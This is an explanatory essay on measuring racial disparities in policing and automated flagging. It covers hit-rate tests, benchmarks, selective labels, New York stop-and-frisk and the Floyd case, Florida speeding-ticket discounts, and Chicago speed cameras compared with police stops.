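The software may also make more errors with one group than another. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent of B's innocent accounts and 1 per cent of A's, innocent people in B are twice as likely to come under suspicion. Yet a smaller share of B's flags will be correct, so police who treat all guilty people alike and all innocent people alike will act on B's flags less often. As in New Orleans, B could then appear from the records to be treated leniently.

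Han and colleagues give two examples of accurate AI. The first recognises gunshots and alerts police to the location, but officers still have to decide whom to stop when they arrive. A high share of the people they stop could be innocent even if the detector never makes a mistake. The second, a face-recognition system that searches street footage for wanted people, fits the proposition better because it identifies a person.

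A gap of zero doesn't show that the system is fair, either. When the software flags 45 per cent of A's offenders and 90 per cent of B's, a lottery selects about 9 per cent of the flags from each group for pursuit. The gap among reported people is zero, but B's offenders are still twice as likely to be pursued. Han and colleagues prove only that a gap other than zero means unequal treatment somewhere in reporting or policing.

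Even that result depends on their central assumption that race and guilt are unrelated within the same context. In the two cities, they used the police precinct as a proxy for context, but streets within a precinct can be very different. The result also depends on what else counts as context. In the agency that requires a police record, a flagged person with a record has a 69 per cent chance of selection in either group, and a flagged person without one has no chance. An analyst who treats the record as context will therefore find no gap, while one who leaves it out will find a ratio of 4. If unequal policing produced the records, leaving them out is the better choice, because adjusting for them hides the effect of that policing.

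### Compared with whom?

Researchers rarely know how many people offend, so they often compare a group's share of enforcement with its share of a benchmark population. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) lists benchmarks that others have tried, including residents, licensed drivers and crime suspects. One team used drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes as a rough sample of who is on the road.

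The measured racial disparity in enforcement can depend heavily on what counts as an offence. In *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) divided the marijuana incidents police recorded by the estimated number of offences, for Black and white people in 2,083 counties. When they counted each day of marijuana use as an offence, the enforcement rate for Black people was more than twice the rate for white people in 1,494 counties. When they counted only days on which people bought marijuana in public, this was true in only 574 counties. Young Black men reported buying in public about twice as often as young white men, and police are more likely to notice a sale on the street than one in a flat.

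Days of use seem the better benchmark for whether people who break the same law run the same risk, while public purchases are better for testing whether officers treat visible offences alike. Butcher and colleagues conclude that enforcement focuses on visible conduct rather than on the most illegal conduct. Software that searched private messages as thoroughly as police watch street corners might narrow the part of the disparity that results from this focus, since it would raise detection most for people who now deal out of sight.

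Counting residents has a further drawback, because people travel. Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, studied New York police stops from 2003 to 2013. They wanted to know how much more likely police were to use force on a Black person than on a white person in a comparable encounter. Their estimate multiplies three ratios:

- the rate of force among stopped Black people, divided by the rate among stopped white people
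- the number of Black people stopped for each white person stopped
- the number of white people for each Black person among those police could encounter

Stop records can't supply the last of these. Suppose that, counting only Black and white people, half of a precinct's residents are Black but only 30 per cent of the people there during the day are. Switching from residents to the daytime population multiplies the estimate by 2.33. Using census figures, Huang and colleagues estimated much less bias in precincts with many Black residents, but most of that pattern disappeared when they used mobile-phone data instead. The phone data came from 2019, years after the stops, although the researchers found that commuting patterns had stayed fairly stable.

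Looking only at people whom police have already stopped avoids the need for a benchmark, but it can hide a disparity. Suppose officers pass 100 Black and 100 white pedestrians who behave alike. They stop 20 people from each group for serious reasons and use force on five in each group. They also stop another 30 Black pedestrians on a whim and use force on three. Among the people stopped, officers used force on eight of 50 Black people, or 16 per cent, and five of 20 white people, or 25 per cent. The rate in the stop records is lower for Black people, even though officers used force on eight of the 100 Black pedestrians they passed and only five of the 100 white pedestrians.

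Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, corrected the New York records for this by assuming various levels of discrimination in stops. At plausible levels, they found a substantial racial disparity in force. But they could not be confident that discrimination by officers explained it, because the same disparity could arise if officers who use force readily were even modestly more likely to patrol blocks where they meet more minority pedestrians. Huang and colleagues, who also studied New York stops, are more confident and call their findings of bias robust to large violations of their assumptions. A log of ignored flags would reduce this uncertainty.

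### Why hit rates mislead

The hit rate is the share of stops, searches or audits that find an offence. If officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, their searches of Black drivers should find contraband less often. A hit-rate test therefore doesn't require data on how many offenders each group contains.

Simoiu and colleagues analysed 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments. Officers searched 3.1 per cent of the white drivers they stopped, 5.4 per cent of the Black drivers and 4.1 per cent of the Hispanic drivers. They found contraband in 32 per cent of the searches of white drivers, 29 per cent of those of Black drivers and 19 per cent of those of Hispanic drivers. The higher search rates and lower hit rates for Black and Hispanic drivers both suggest discrimination against them.

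But hit rates can differ even when officers apply the same standard to everyone. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. Officers can tell which drivers are which, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent. They therefore find contraband in 75 per cent of their searches of white drivers and 50 per cent of their searches of Black drivers. Under a hit-rate test, this gap would count as discrimination against Black drivers, even though officers applied the same 10 per cent threshold to everyone.

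Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination concerns the threshold for searching, so the relevant drivers are those whom officers only just decided to search. But the hit rate averages over everyone they searched, including drivers with drugs in plain view.

Simoiu and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates search thresholds from the search and hit rates of many departments at once. The estimated threshold was a 15 per cent chance of contraband for white drivers, 7 per cent for Black drivers and 6 per cent for Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, 16 per cent of searches of Black drivers succeeded, compared with 13 per cent for white drivers, which a simple hit-rate test would count as bias against white drivers. Yet the estimated threshold there was lower for Black drivers, at 6 per cent compared with 9 per cent for white drivers. All these estimates depend on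 an assumption the model requires about how risk is distributed among drivers.

*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) offers a simpler remedy, finding discrimination only when search rates and hit rates both indicate it. Gaebler and Goel proved that at least one of the two comparisons must be right if, roughly speaking, a person's likelihood of belonging to a given group only rises or only falls as risk increases. In data on 2.8 million California police stops, hit rates alone suggested discrimination against white people in a third of the large agencies. Their 2024 preprint reports that the combined test found discrimination against Black people in 33 of 56 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others.

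The combined test can still fail if guilt is much easier to recognise in one group than in another. Simoiu and colleagues constructed a case in which officers search one group more often and with less success, even though they apply the lower threshold to the other group. This could happen if innocent members of a group expect unfair treatment and act nervously around police, which makes them look guilty. Software could have the same difficulty with a dialect that was rare in its training data.

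A program that applies one cut-off to everyone can also create an unintended double standard. If its scores overstate one group's risk, the same cut-off lets investigators act against that group on weaker evidence. Gaebler and Goel count this as discrimination, using the word to cover more than treating people differently because of their group. This double standard should be easier to detect in software than in a police officer's decisions, because the program stores its scores. An auditor can compare how often flags just above the cut-off prove correct in each group, which largely avoids infra-marginality.

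The agency that requires a police record pursues only real offenders, so its hit rate is 100 per cent for both groups. A hit-rate test would find nothing wrong and the combined test would be inconclusive, even though B's offenders faced four times the risk. As detection becomes more accurate, hit rates will reveal less about how officials choose among the guilty.

### Cases that nobody investigates

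Hit rates also have the same weakness as the child-exploitation task forces' records, which show outcomes only for the leads that officers pursued. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the standard example, bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether they would have returned to court.

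Suppose an agency receives 1,000 flags on people in group B, investigates 100 and confirms 60 offences. The other 900 flags might all be mistaken or all be correct, so the 1,000 could include anywhere from 60 to 960 offenders. The agency can still calculate each group's selection rate, which doesn't depend on guilt, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out for lending and similar decisions. But it can't tell whether a higher rate for B reflects stronger leads or a lower standard.

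*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to judge a system only by the people it selected, and proposes training a model to predict the missing outcomes. In the example, investigators presumably picked the 100 flags that looked most promising, so the share of correct flags among the rest is probably lower than 60 per cent. A crude model might miss this and apply the 60 per cent to the uninvestigated flags too. Investigators may also have relied on something that the data omit, such as the tone of a chat. In that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible answers. A single figure also requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, selection was unrelated to the outcome.

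Investigating a random sample of flags, much as tax authorities audit some returns at random, avoids that assumption. But it would reveal nothing about offenders the software never flagged, such as the 4,400 it misses in group A when it catches only 45 per cent of that group's offenders. To find them, the agency would have to check some unflagged people, which is routine for tax returns but much harder to justify for private messages.

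## What did stop-and-frisk show about cheap stops and loose standards?

New York's police checked very large numbers of people long before software could. An officer on patrol could stop a pedestrian, ask a few questions and pat down their clothes in minutes. In 2011 officers recorded 686,000 stops and found nothing in most of them.

### A legal standard without a number

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court allowed police to detain a person briefly on "reasonable suspicion", meaning the officer can point to specific facts that suggest a crime. This takes more than a hunch but less than probable cause, the standard for an arrest. Before frisking the person (patting down their outer clothing), the officer must also reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. Courts have never said how probable the crime has to be, so a stop with a one-in-three chance of finding something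 and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance might both pass if the officer describes them in the right words.

New York officers gave their reasons for a stop by ticking boxes on a form, the UF-250. Judge Shira Scheindlin (2013), in *Floyd v. City of New York*, noted that they ticked "furtive movements" on roughly 42 per cent of forms and "high crime area" on roughly 55 per cent. The first can describe anyone who looks nervous, and the second applies to everyone on the street. The form didn't require officers to explain either. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of stops in which the officer named no specific suspected crime rose from 1 to 36 per cent.

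Police managers wanted more stops. Evidence at the trial showed that officers had targets to meet and risked trouble if they missed them. The annual number of stops more than doubled from 314,000 in 2004 to its peak in 2011. A fruitless stop took a few minutes of an officer's time, and any other harm fell on the person stopped.

### What 4.4 million stops found

*Floyd* was a class action by Black and Hispanic people the police had stopped, and it covered 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Six per cent of the stops led to an arrest, another 6 per cent to a summons, and the remaining 88 per cent to no further police action. Officers frisked the person in just over half of all stops and found a weapon in 1.5 per cent of those frisks. They seized a gun in about one stop in 1,000.

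Of the people stopped, 52 per cent were Black, 31 per cent Hispanic and 10 per cent white, in a city whose residents were 23 per cent Black, 29 per cent Hispanic and 33 per cent white. Officers seized weapons in 1.0 per cent of stops of Black people, 1.1 per cent of stops of Hispanic people and 1.4 per cent of stops of white people. They recorded using force in 23 per cent of stops of Black people, 24 per cent of stops of Hispanic people and 17 per cent of stops of white people.

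The plaintiffs' expert, Jeffrey Fagan, estimated from the ticked boxes that at least 200,000 stops, or about 5 per cent, lacked reasonable suspicion. His method favoured the police because it didn't count a stop as unjustified when the form had only "furtive movements" and "high crime area" ticked. Scheindlin thought the true number was probably far higher, partly because the forms gave only the officers' side and officers didn't complete one for every stop.

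The two sides also disagreed about the right benchmark. The city argued that the racial mix of stops should match that of local crime suspects. Scheindlin rejected this because the people stopped were overwhelmingly innocent, and nothing suggests that innocent people in an area have the same racial mix as its suspects. She preferred Fagan's benchmark, which combined the local population with local crime rates. By that benchmark, police made more stops in areas with more Black and Hispanic residents, even after accounting for crime. She held the city liable for violating the Fourth Amendment and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and did not judge whether the stops reduced crime.

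### Neighbourhood or race?

Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007), in *An Analysis of the New York City Police Department's “Stop-and-Frisk” Policy*, had already tried to account for differences in offending. Their data covered 125,000 stops over 15 months, according to a blog post by Gelman (2005). The study compared each group's stops with that group's earlier arrests in the same precinct. Suppose police in one precinct had previously arrested 300 Black people and 100 white people. If stops followed arrests, officers would stop three Black people for every white person, so a ratio of five to one would need another explanation. The study combined these comparisons in a multilevel model, which lets precincts differ while pooling what they have in common. After this adjustment, police still stopped Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. Since arrests also reflect past policing, this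 benchmark may have understated the disparity.

*Do NYPD's Pedestrian Stop Data Indicate Racial Bias?* (Ridgeway, 2008) analysed half a million stops from 2006 and found racial differences much smaller than the raw figures suggested. Ridgeway also compared officers with one another and, according to *Precinct or Prejudice* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016), identified only 15 out of 3,000 who stopped unusually many Black and Hispanic people. Such a comparison can identify an officer whose stops differ from those of colleagues, but it can't detect a low standard that the whole department shares.

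Goel and colleagues instead estimated how likely each stop was to succeed, using only what an officer could have known beforehand, such as the place, the time, the reasons ticked on the form, the person's appearance and how often officers had recently found weapons in nearby stops. They chose the 760,000 stops between 2008 and 2012 in which officers suspected illegal possession of a weapon, because the officer either found a weapon or didn't. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to about 300,000 stops from 2009 and 2010. When they tested it on 288,000 stops from 2011 and 2012, its predictions closely matched the results.

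On average, these later stops had a 3 per cent chance of finding a weapon. In 43 per cent of them, the chance was below 1 per cent. It was that low in 49 per cent of the stops of Black people, 34 per cent of the stops of Hispanic people and 19 per cent of the stops of white people.

Much of this gap came from where police made the stops. Citywide, the hit rate for white people was 4.5 times the rate for Black people, but within the same precinct and type of location it was only about twice as high. To isolate race, Goel and colleagues used the model to predict the hit rate for stops of Black people if each person had been white and all else were the same. The predicted rate was 3.8 per cent, compared with an actual 2.5 per cent. That suggests officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence, although infra-marginality can distort this comparison too.

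In public housing, location mattered more than race. Stops of Black people there had a hit rate of 1 per cent. The predicted rate was 1.3 per cent if the same people had been white, and 2 per cent if they had instead been stopped on the street in the same precinct. A lower standard for stops in public housing therefore mainly affected Black and Hispanic residents, and would have done so even if no officer had considered race.

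### Half the weapons from 6 per cent of the stops

Goel and colleagues then ranked the 2011 and 2012 stops by their predicted chance of finding a weapon. The top 6 per cent accounted for half of the weapons found, and the top 58 per cent for nine-tenths. Since the average hit rate was 3 per cent, about one in four stops in the top 6 per cent found a weapon, compared with roughly one in 60 of the others.

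Dropping the least promising stops would also have reduced the disparity, because Black people made up a larger share of those stops. They accounted for 61 per cent of all the weapon stops but 44 per cent of the most promising tenth, which is still nearly twice their share of the city's population. Making only the stops in that tenth would have cut the number of Black people stopped by about 93 per cent.

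Officers can't run a regression before each stop, so the researchers also devised a points system. A suspicious object scores three points, a suspicious bulge one, and the sights or sounds of criminal activity one. The officer makes the stop if the total reaches a threshold set for the area. Using this rule, officers would have found half the weapons with 8 per cent of the stops. "Furtive movements" earns no points because it added nothing to the prediction.

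These results probably overstate somewhat how well the ranking would work in use. Officers filled in the forms after the stop, and one who had just found a knife may have been more inclined to tick "suspicious object". Officers who knew how stops were scored could also learn which boxes to tick. Because the data contain only people whom officers chose to stop, the model can be used to rule out bad stops but not to identify people officers overlooked.

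A supporter of the old policy could also object that half the weapons would not have been found, and that frequent stops discourage people from carrying weapons. The records aren't enough to settle the second point, but they show that 77 per cent of the weapons found between 2008 and 2012 were knives and only 12 per cent were guns.

### After the stops fell

In the last four months of 2013, after court rulings against the policy and the election of a mayor who opposed it, officers made 3,985 weapon stops, 88 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2012. The hit rate rose from 3 to 11 per cent, so the number of weapons found fell by just over half, from roughly 1,000 to 440. Goel and colleagues estimated that their model could have reached a 17 per cent hit rate with the same number of stops.

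The court appointed a monitor to oversee the reforms. Denerstein (2024), in *Twentieth Report of the Independent Monitor*, set out how recorded stops changed over the following decade:

| | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded stops | 191,851 | 15,102 |
| Black share of stops | 54.4% | 58.7% |
| Hispanic share of stops | 28.6% | 29.6% |
| White share of stops | 10.9% | 7.1% |
| Stops per 1,000 Black residents | 55.5 | 5.2 |
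| Stops per 1,000 residents neither Black nor Hispanic | 7.7 | 0.4 |

Police stopped far fewer Black people, but the ratio between the last two rows rose from about 7 to 13. The ranking would have lowered the Black share by removing the weakest stops first. The actual cutback reduced stops of every group by more than 90 per cent, so the shares barely moved. The decline was an enormous improvement for a Black resident who was tired of being stopped, but it did not resolve the complaint that stops were unevenly spread.

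Treatment after the stop became more equal. Denerstein found no substantial racial gaps in arrests, summonses or the use of force by 2022, though officers searched 45 per cent of the Hispanic people they stopped, compared with 36.5 per cent of comparable people who were neither Black nor Hispanic. A few areas also had many more stops of Black and Hispanic people than their levels of crime and poverty would predict.

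Crime in New York fell substantially after the police widely adopted stop-and-frisk in the early 1990s, but Goel and colleagues caution that it is difficult to test whether the stops caused the decline. The later cutback in stops doesn't isolate their effect on crime either, because it coincided with a change of mayor.

*Thirty-Second Report* (Denerstein, 2026) found that in the last quarter of 2025, 91 per cent of the stops that the monitor's team audited were lawful, as were 76 per cent of frisks and 75 per cent of searches. When officers were responding to a 911 or 311 call, 95 per cent of stops were lawful, compared with 83 per cent when they acted only on their own observations. Lawful stops led to an arrest 38 per cent of the time and unlawful ones 5 per cent.

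Nearly half of all reported stops begin with an officer's own observations (Denerstein, 2026, *2025 End of Year Monitor Update*). Specialised units rely on these stops the most, and only 83 per cent of those units' stops in 2025 were lawful, compared with 94 per cent for other officers (Amsterdam News, 2026). In an earlier audit of one such unit, 97 per cent of the people stopped were Black or Hispanic men.

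### From street stops to flags

A flag takes even less effort than a stop, so agencies are at least as tempted to accept weak evidence. When the hypothetical classifier for new abuse images flagged an image, it was right less than 1 per cent of the time, a rate as poor as that of the weapon stops that troubled Goel and colleagues. Software needs a numerical cut-off, which makes its standard easier to inspect than "reasonable suspicion", but an agency can still set the number very low. If managers judge staff by how many flags they act on, investigators will have the same reason as officers with stop targets to accept weak leads.

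The difference between 911 calls and officers' own observations suggests that the content of a flag matters too. A match to a known illegal image resembles a call about a particular event. A flag for "unusual behaviour" is closer to an officer citing "furtive movements", and a program that adds points for a high-crime neighbourhood applies the old tick-box to everyone who lives there. If the program is trained on police records, it may also send officers back to the places they already watch, a feedback loop also seen in predictive policing.

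Unlike a stop, a flag involves no physical encounter, and a mistaken flag that nobody pursues may do its subject no harm. But the plaintiffs in *Floyd* knew that police had stopped them and could testify about it, whereas people wrongly flagged by software may never learn that they have anything to challenge.

Software can log its own flags, but officers have to write the records of their stops. On the website NYPD Monitor, Denerstein's team estimates that officers failed to report more than 5,500 stops properly in 2025, or 18 per cent of the total.

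Even a complete record does little good if reviewers approve almost everything. In the last quarter of 2025, the monitor's team judged 9 per cent of audited stops unlawful, while the officers' supervisors had objected to only 2 per cent. In the first half of 2025, the department's internal auditors found 305 unlawful stops. Local commands took no action in 97 of these cases and issued formal discipline in eight.

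Reviewers also lack capacity. Researchers who work with the monitor write in Vital City that a monitor can review by hand only a couple of thousand of the nearly five million body-camera videos produced each year. Their court-approved study, published in April (NYPD Monitor 2026), found that machine-learning models can use the language in the recordings to distinguish stops from encounters in which the person is free to leave. The models could find many of the stops that officers fail to report, but the department would still have to decide which officers to discipline.

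## Does a camera treat drivers more equally than an officer?

Almost every driver eventually breaks a traffic rule, whether by drifting slightly over the limit, changing lanes without signalling, or driving with a broken light or an expired registration. An officer who watches 300 cars pass in an hour and has time to stop four can find a lawful reason to stop almost any of them. Police therefore had far more traffic offences than they could pursue long before software began flagging them.

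### A lawful reason to stop almost anyone

In a pretextual stop, an officer stops a driver for a minor violation in order to look for something else, usually drugs or guns. The Supreme Court ruled on one in *Whren v. United States* (1996). Plain-clothes vice officers in Washington, DC, became suspicious of a truck that waited at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds in an area known for drugs. The truck then turned without signalling and drove off fast. The officers stopped it, and one saw what looked like bags of crack cocaine in the hands of the passenger, Whren.

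Whren and the driver argued that the traffic violation was an excuse for the stop. Police rules barred plain-clothes officers in unmarked cars from making traffic stops unless the violation posed an immediate threat to safety. The defendants wanted courts to ask whether a reasonable officer would have made the stop for the traffic violation alone.

The Court unanimously refused. If an officer has probable cause to believe that a driver has broken a traffic rule, the stop is lawful under the Fourth Amendment, whatever the officer's real motive. The Court added that drivers who think an officer stopped them because of their race can bring an equal-protection claim, but such claims are hard to prove. Unlike the vague standard for a street stop, the standard for a traffic stop is clear and very easy to meet.

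After a 2015 agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Chicago police stopped far fewer pedestrians and came to rely heavily on traffic stops. Traffic stops rose from under 200,000 in 2016 to over 570,000 in 2023, and the ACLU calls them the "new stop-and-frisk", according to *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (Levinson, 2024). More than half of the 2023 stops concerned number plates, registration or equipment.

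### Before and after dark

Stop records don't show which drivers an officer noticed and let pass. Researchers can partly get around this by comparing stops in daylight with stops after dark, when officers find it harder to see a driver's race. If officers use race to decide whom to stop, Black drivers should make up a smaller share of stops after dark. Different people are on the road at 5 pm and 9 pm, so researchers compare stops at the same time of day in different seasons. At 7 pm, for instance, it may be dark in winter and light in summer. A stricter version of the test uses only stops from the weeks around a daylight-saving clock change.

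The Stanford Open Policing Project, which collects stop records from across the United States, used this test in a study of nearly 100 million stops. In Texas, about 25 per cent of the drivers police stopped just before sunset were Black, compared with about 20 per cent just after dusk, according to Stanford Journalism's *Stanford Open Policing Project analyzed data from nearly 100 million traffic stops*.

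The test assumes that nothing else relevant changes at nightfall. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) assumes that drivers' risk of carrying contraband doesn't change abruptly around twilight. For traffic stops, the way each group drives must not change either. Street lamps can make the test understate discrimination, because they let officers see who is driving after dark. Broken tail lights can too if they are more common on Black drivers' cars, because officers notice them mainly at night, which raises the Black share of stops after dark.

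The test also detects only discrimination that depends on seeing the driver. If a department sent every patrol to Black neighbourhoods because of who lived there, the Black share of stops would be high both day and night, so the test would miss this discrimination.

### The nine-mile-an-hour ticket

Officers can also choose what speed to write on the ticket after a stop. In Florida, a ticket for driving 10 miles an hour over the limit costs about $75 more than a ticket for 9. In *A Few Bad Apples?*, Goncalves and Mello (2021) studied the speeding tickets that the Florida Highway Patrol wrote between 2005 and 2015. Over 30 per cent were for exactly 9 miles an hour over, and fewer than 1 per cent were for 8 or 10. Drivers can't plausibly have produced that pattern, so officers must have written down lower speeds than they measured.

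White drivers received 34 per cent of their tickets at the speed with the lower fine, compared with 25 per cent for minority drivers, according to Goncalves and Mello's EconoFact summary, *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021). The tickets don't record the original speed, so minority drivers might have been going faster. To check this, Goncalves and Mello estimated each group's speed using tickets from the roughly one-third of officers who almost never gave discounts. This works if strict and lenient officers stop similar drivers, which appeared to be true within the same place and time. The strict officers' tickets suggested that minority drivers were going only about 1 mile an hour faster, too little to explain the gap.

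In a model from Goncalves and Mello's 2018 draft, unequal treatment accounted for 83 per cent of the gap within a given location, and speed for 17 per cent. The officer has already measured the driver's speed and does not need to use race to guess whether the driver is guilty. Prejudice is therefore a more likely explanation than it would be if the officer were deciding whom to search.

The published paper estimates that 42 per cent of officers discriminated, so dismissing the worst 5 per cent would barely reduce the overall gap. Moving officers between counties would reduce it much more. The strictest officers tended to work in counties with many minority drivers, and the gap almost disappeared in a simulation that sent lenient officers there instead. Much of the disparity therefore came from where officers worked, and even officers who treated everyone alike contributed to it.

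A camera doesn't give drivers a discount by recording a lower speed, as an officer can. If every ticket for 9 miles an hour over the limit included such a discount, worth $75, charging the true speed would raise the average fine by about $26 for white drivers and $19 for minority drivers. That would close a gap of about $7 a ticket by making both groups pay more.

### The same speed on the same road

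Ticket records, like New York's stop records, can hide a disparity because they leave out everyone officers didn't stop. A Cato Institute research brief gives the example of officers who stop minority drivers at any speed but stop only the fastest white drivers.

*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), by Aggarwal and colleagues, avoids this problem by using data from Lyft, a ride-hailing company whose app records each driver's position every 10 seconds. The researchers calculated the speeds of 222,838 Florida drivers between 2017 and 2020 and matched the drivers to state citation records. For each citation, they searched the minutes before the stop for the moment that probably prompted it. They could then compare ticketed drivers with drivers who passed the same place at the same speed but weren't ticketed.

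Minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely than white drivers to receive a speeding ticket at the same speed, and paid 23 to 34 per cent more in fines, depending on the statistical model. The researchers trained software to infer race from drivers' profile photographs, names and home areas, using the race that some drivers had given when they registered to vote. Such software will misclassify some people, and random mistakes would usually make a racial gap look smaller than it is.

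The study covers a great many drivers but only about 1,400 speeding citations, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). Lyft drivers also have a strong reason to drive carefully, so the result may not hold for other drivers. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to animus against minorities, because minority and white drivers had similar rates of accidents and repeat offences. Those rates are evidence against the idea that officers were targeting more dangerous drivers. But they don't rule out every other explanation, such as a broken light that GPS data can't show, so the evidence that race affected who received a ticket is stronger than the evidence about why.

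The bias can also cost drivers money, because insurers typically raise premiums after a speeding ticket. An insurer that never asks about race will still charge minority drivers more for the same driving if police cite them more often.

### Where the patrol car waits

The Lyft study compares drivers in the same place, so by design it leaves out the effect of where police patrol. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) measured that effect in ten American cities in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*. They used phone data from about 25 million trips to calculate the share of driving time spent at least 15 kilometres an hour over the limit in each police beat (the area a patrol covers), and compared this with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding.

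Speeding was almost unrelated to a neighbourhood's racial make-up, but the number of speeding stops often varied with it. The results imply that, for the same amount of driving and speeding, a beat in Mesa, Arizona, whose residents were 75 per cent non-white had almost three times as many speeding stops as one that was 75 per cent white. In Houston, the mostly non-white beat had little more than half as many stops as the mostly white one. Across the ten cities, the mostly non-white beat had about 20 per cent more stops on average.

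Police made between 56 and 76 per cent of a city's speeding stops in areas with 10 per cent of its residents. Because enforcement is so concentrated, moving a few patrols in a segregated city can change the racial mix of drivers who receive tickets, even if the officers are fair. A city that replaces patrols with cameras still has to choose where to put them.

The disparity was larger when Cai and colleagues counted traffic stops of every kind. Without adjustment for offending, the mostly non-white beat had about a third more speeding stops on average but roughly twice as many stops overall. This may be because officers have more discretion over whether to stop a car for a cracked windscreen than for going 30 miles an hour over the limit. But the researchers couldn't tell from their data whether cars in those beats also had more defects.

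### Cameras and police on Chicago's roads

*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, compared camera tickets and police stops in Chicago with the estimated racial mix of drivers on each road. On roads where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54 per cent of the camera tickets and about 70 per cent of the police stops. A Black driver on such a road was therefore about 1.2 times as likely as another driver to get a camera ticket and 2.3 times as likely to be stopped. Where half of the drivers were white, white drivers accounted for about half of the camera tickets and less than 20 per cent of the stops.

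In UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*, Nebiyou Tilahun, one of the researchers, points out that the gap can't be explained simply by police patrolling Black neighbourhoods more, because the study compares tickets and stops with the traffic on the same roads. Tilahun could not say why cameras also ticketed slightly more Black drivers than expected, but suggested that age might play a part. The study compares tickets with the number of drivers rather than the number of speeding drivers, so a group with more young people could receive more tickets from a perfectly accurate camera if young people speed more.

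The researchers had to find out people's race in a different way for each part of the comparison:

- For police stops, they used the race that the officer wrote in the report.
- For camera tickets, they used the racial make-up of the census tract (a small area defined for the census) to which the city had mailed the ticket.
- For traffic, they used a database that estimates the racial mix of drivers from phone locations.

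Officers don't always record a driver's race consistently. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* uses records from Arizona, Colorado and Texas in which officers listed the same driver as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. The address method has a more serious weakness. If Black people make up half of a tract's residents but receive 70 of every 100 camera tickets sent there, the method still counts only 50 of those tickets as going to Black drivers. It also relies on the address of the car's owner, who may have lent the car to someone else. Phones don't record race either, so the traffic estimates probably also depend on where people live. If so, they will tend to agree with the camera figures partly because both miss racial differences within a neighbourhood.

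Chicago is highly segregated, so an address predicts race better there than in most cities. Errors in inferring race from addresses would have to be very large to explain the whole difference between 54 and 70 per cent, but the camera figure is still less reliable than the police figure.

The two methods also target different offences. In the stop records that Cai and colleagues used, only 3 per cent of Chicago's traffic stops were for speeding. Many of the others were for vehicle defects, which speed cameras don't detect and which may be more common on poorer people's cars. The study also used a single day of traffic in 2020 to represent who was driving in 2019, the year of the stops and tickets it analysed, according to the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024). A better test would compare speeding stops with speeding tickets on the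 same road at the same time of day. The Lyft study comes closer to this for police enforcement, and it also found unequal treatment, though the disparity was smaller.

### Who pays the camera fines

Levinson describes cameras as "equal opportunity ticketers". Yet ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, had reported in January 2022 that households in Chicago's majority-Black and majority-Hispanic ZIP codes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of households in white areas from 2015 to 2019. In Black neighbourhoods, the penalties totalled more than half a billion dollars over 15 years and contributed to thousands of vehicle impoundments, licence suspensions and bankruptcies. According to Streetsblog California's *When Speed Cameras Are Racist* (2022), critics objected that the reporters knew only the racial make-up of ZIP codes. The objection is fair, but it applies almost equally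 to the camera figures from Xu and colleagues, which also rely on addresses.

*Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022), a study for the city government, found a similar pattern in 2.7 million tickets to Chicago residents. Majority-Black areas had the most tickets per household, followed by majority-Latino areas. Tilahun also worked on the study that found cameras much more even-handed than police. The two findings are compatible because this study measures tickets per household, while the other compares who gets tickets with who drives on a particular road.

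Two hypothetical neighbourhoods, A and B, show how both can be true. In each, drivers receive one $100 ticket for every 5,000 times they pass a camera. But people in B have to drive further to work and the shops, and pass cameras twice as often. They also have less money, so more of them pay late, which doubles the fine. The shares of tickets with late fees are the ones Sutton and Tilahun found for upper-income and low-income residents.

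| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Times each household passes a camera per month | 100 | 200 |
| Tickets per month | 20 | 40 |
| Share of tickets with late fees | 17% | 46% |
| Total owed per month | $2,340 | $5,840 |

The camera treats every passing car identically, but households in B receive twice as many tickets and owe 2.5 times as much. Late fees are the easiest part of this disparity to change. Sutton and Tilahun recommended capping them, ending the doubling of fines, and basing penalties on ability to pay.

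The number of cameras doesn't explain the neighbourhood gap, and their placement near freeways explains only a small part of it. Sutton and Tilahun didn't find significantly more cameras near majority-Black or majority-Latino areas. Red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway made up about 13 per cent of red-light cameras but issued 31 per cent of the tickets, about three times as many each as the others. They made up 21 per cent of the cameras in majority-Black neighbourhoods. At the citywide ticket rates, that larger share would raise the average number of tickets per camera there by only about 13 per cent, much too little to explain a doubling.

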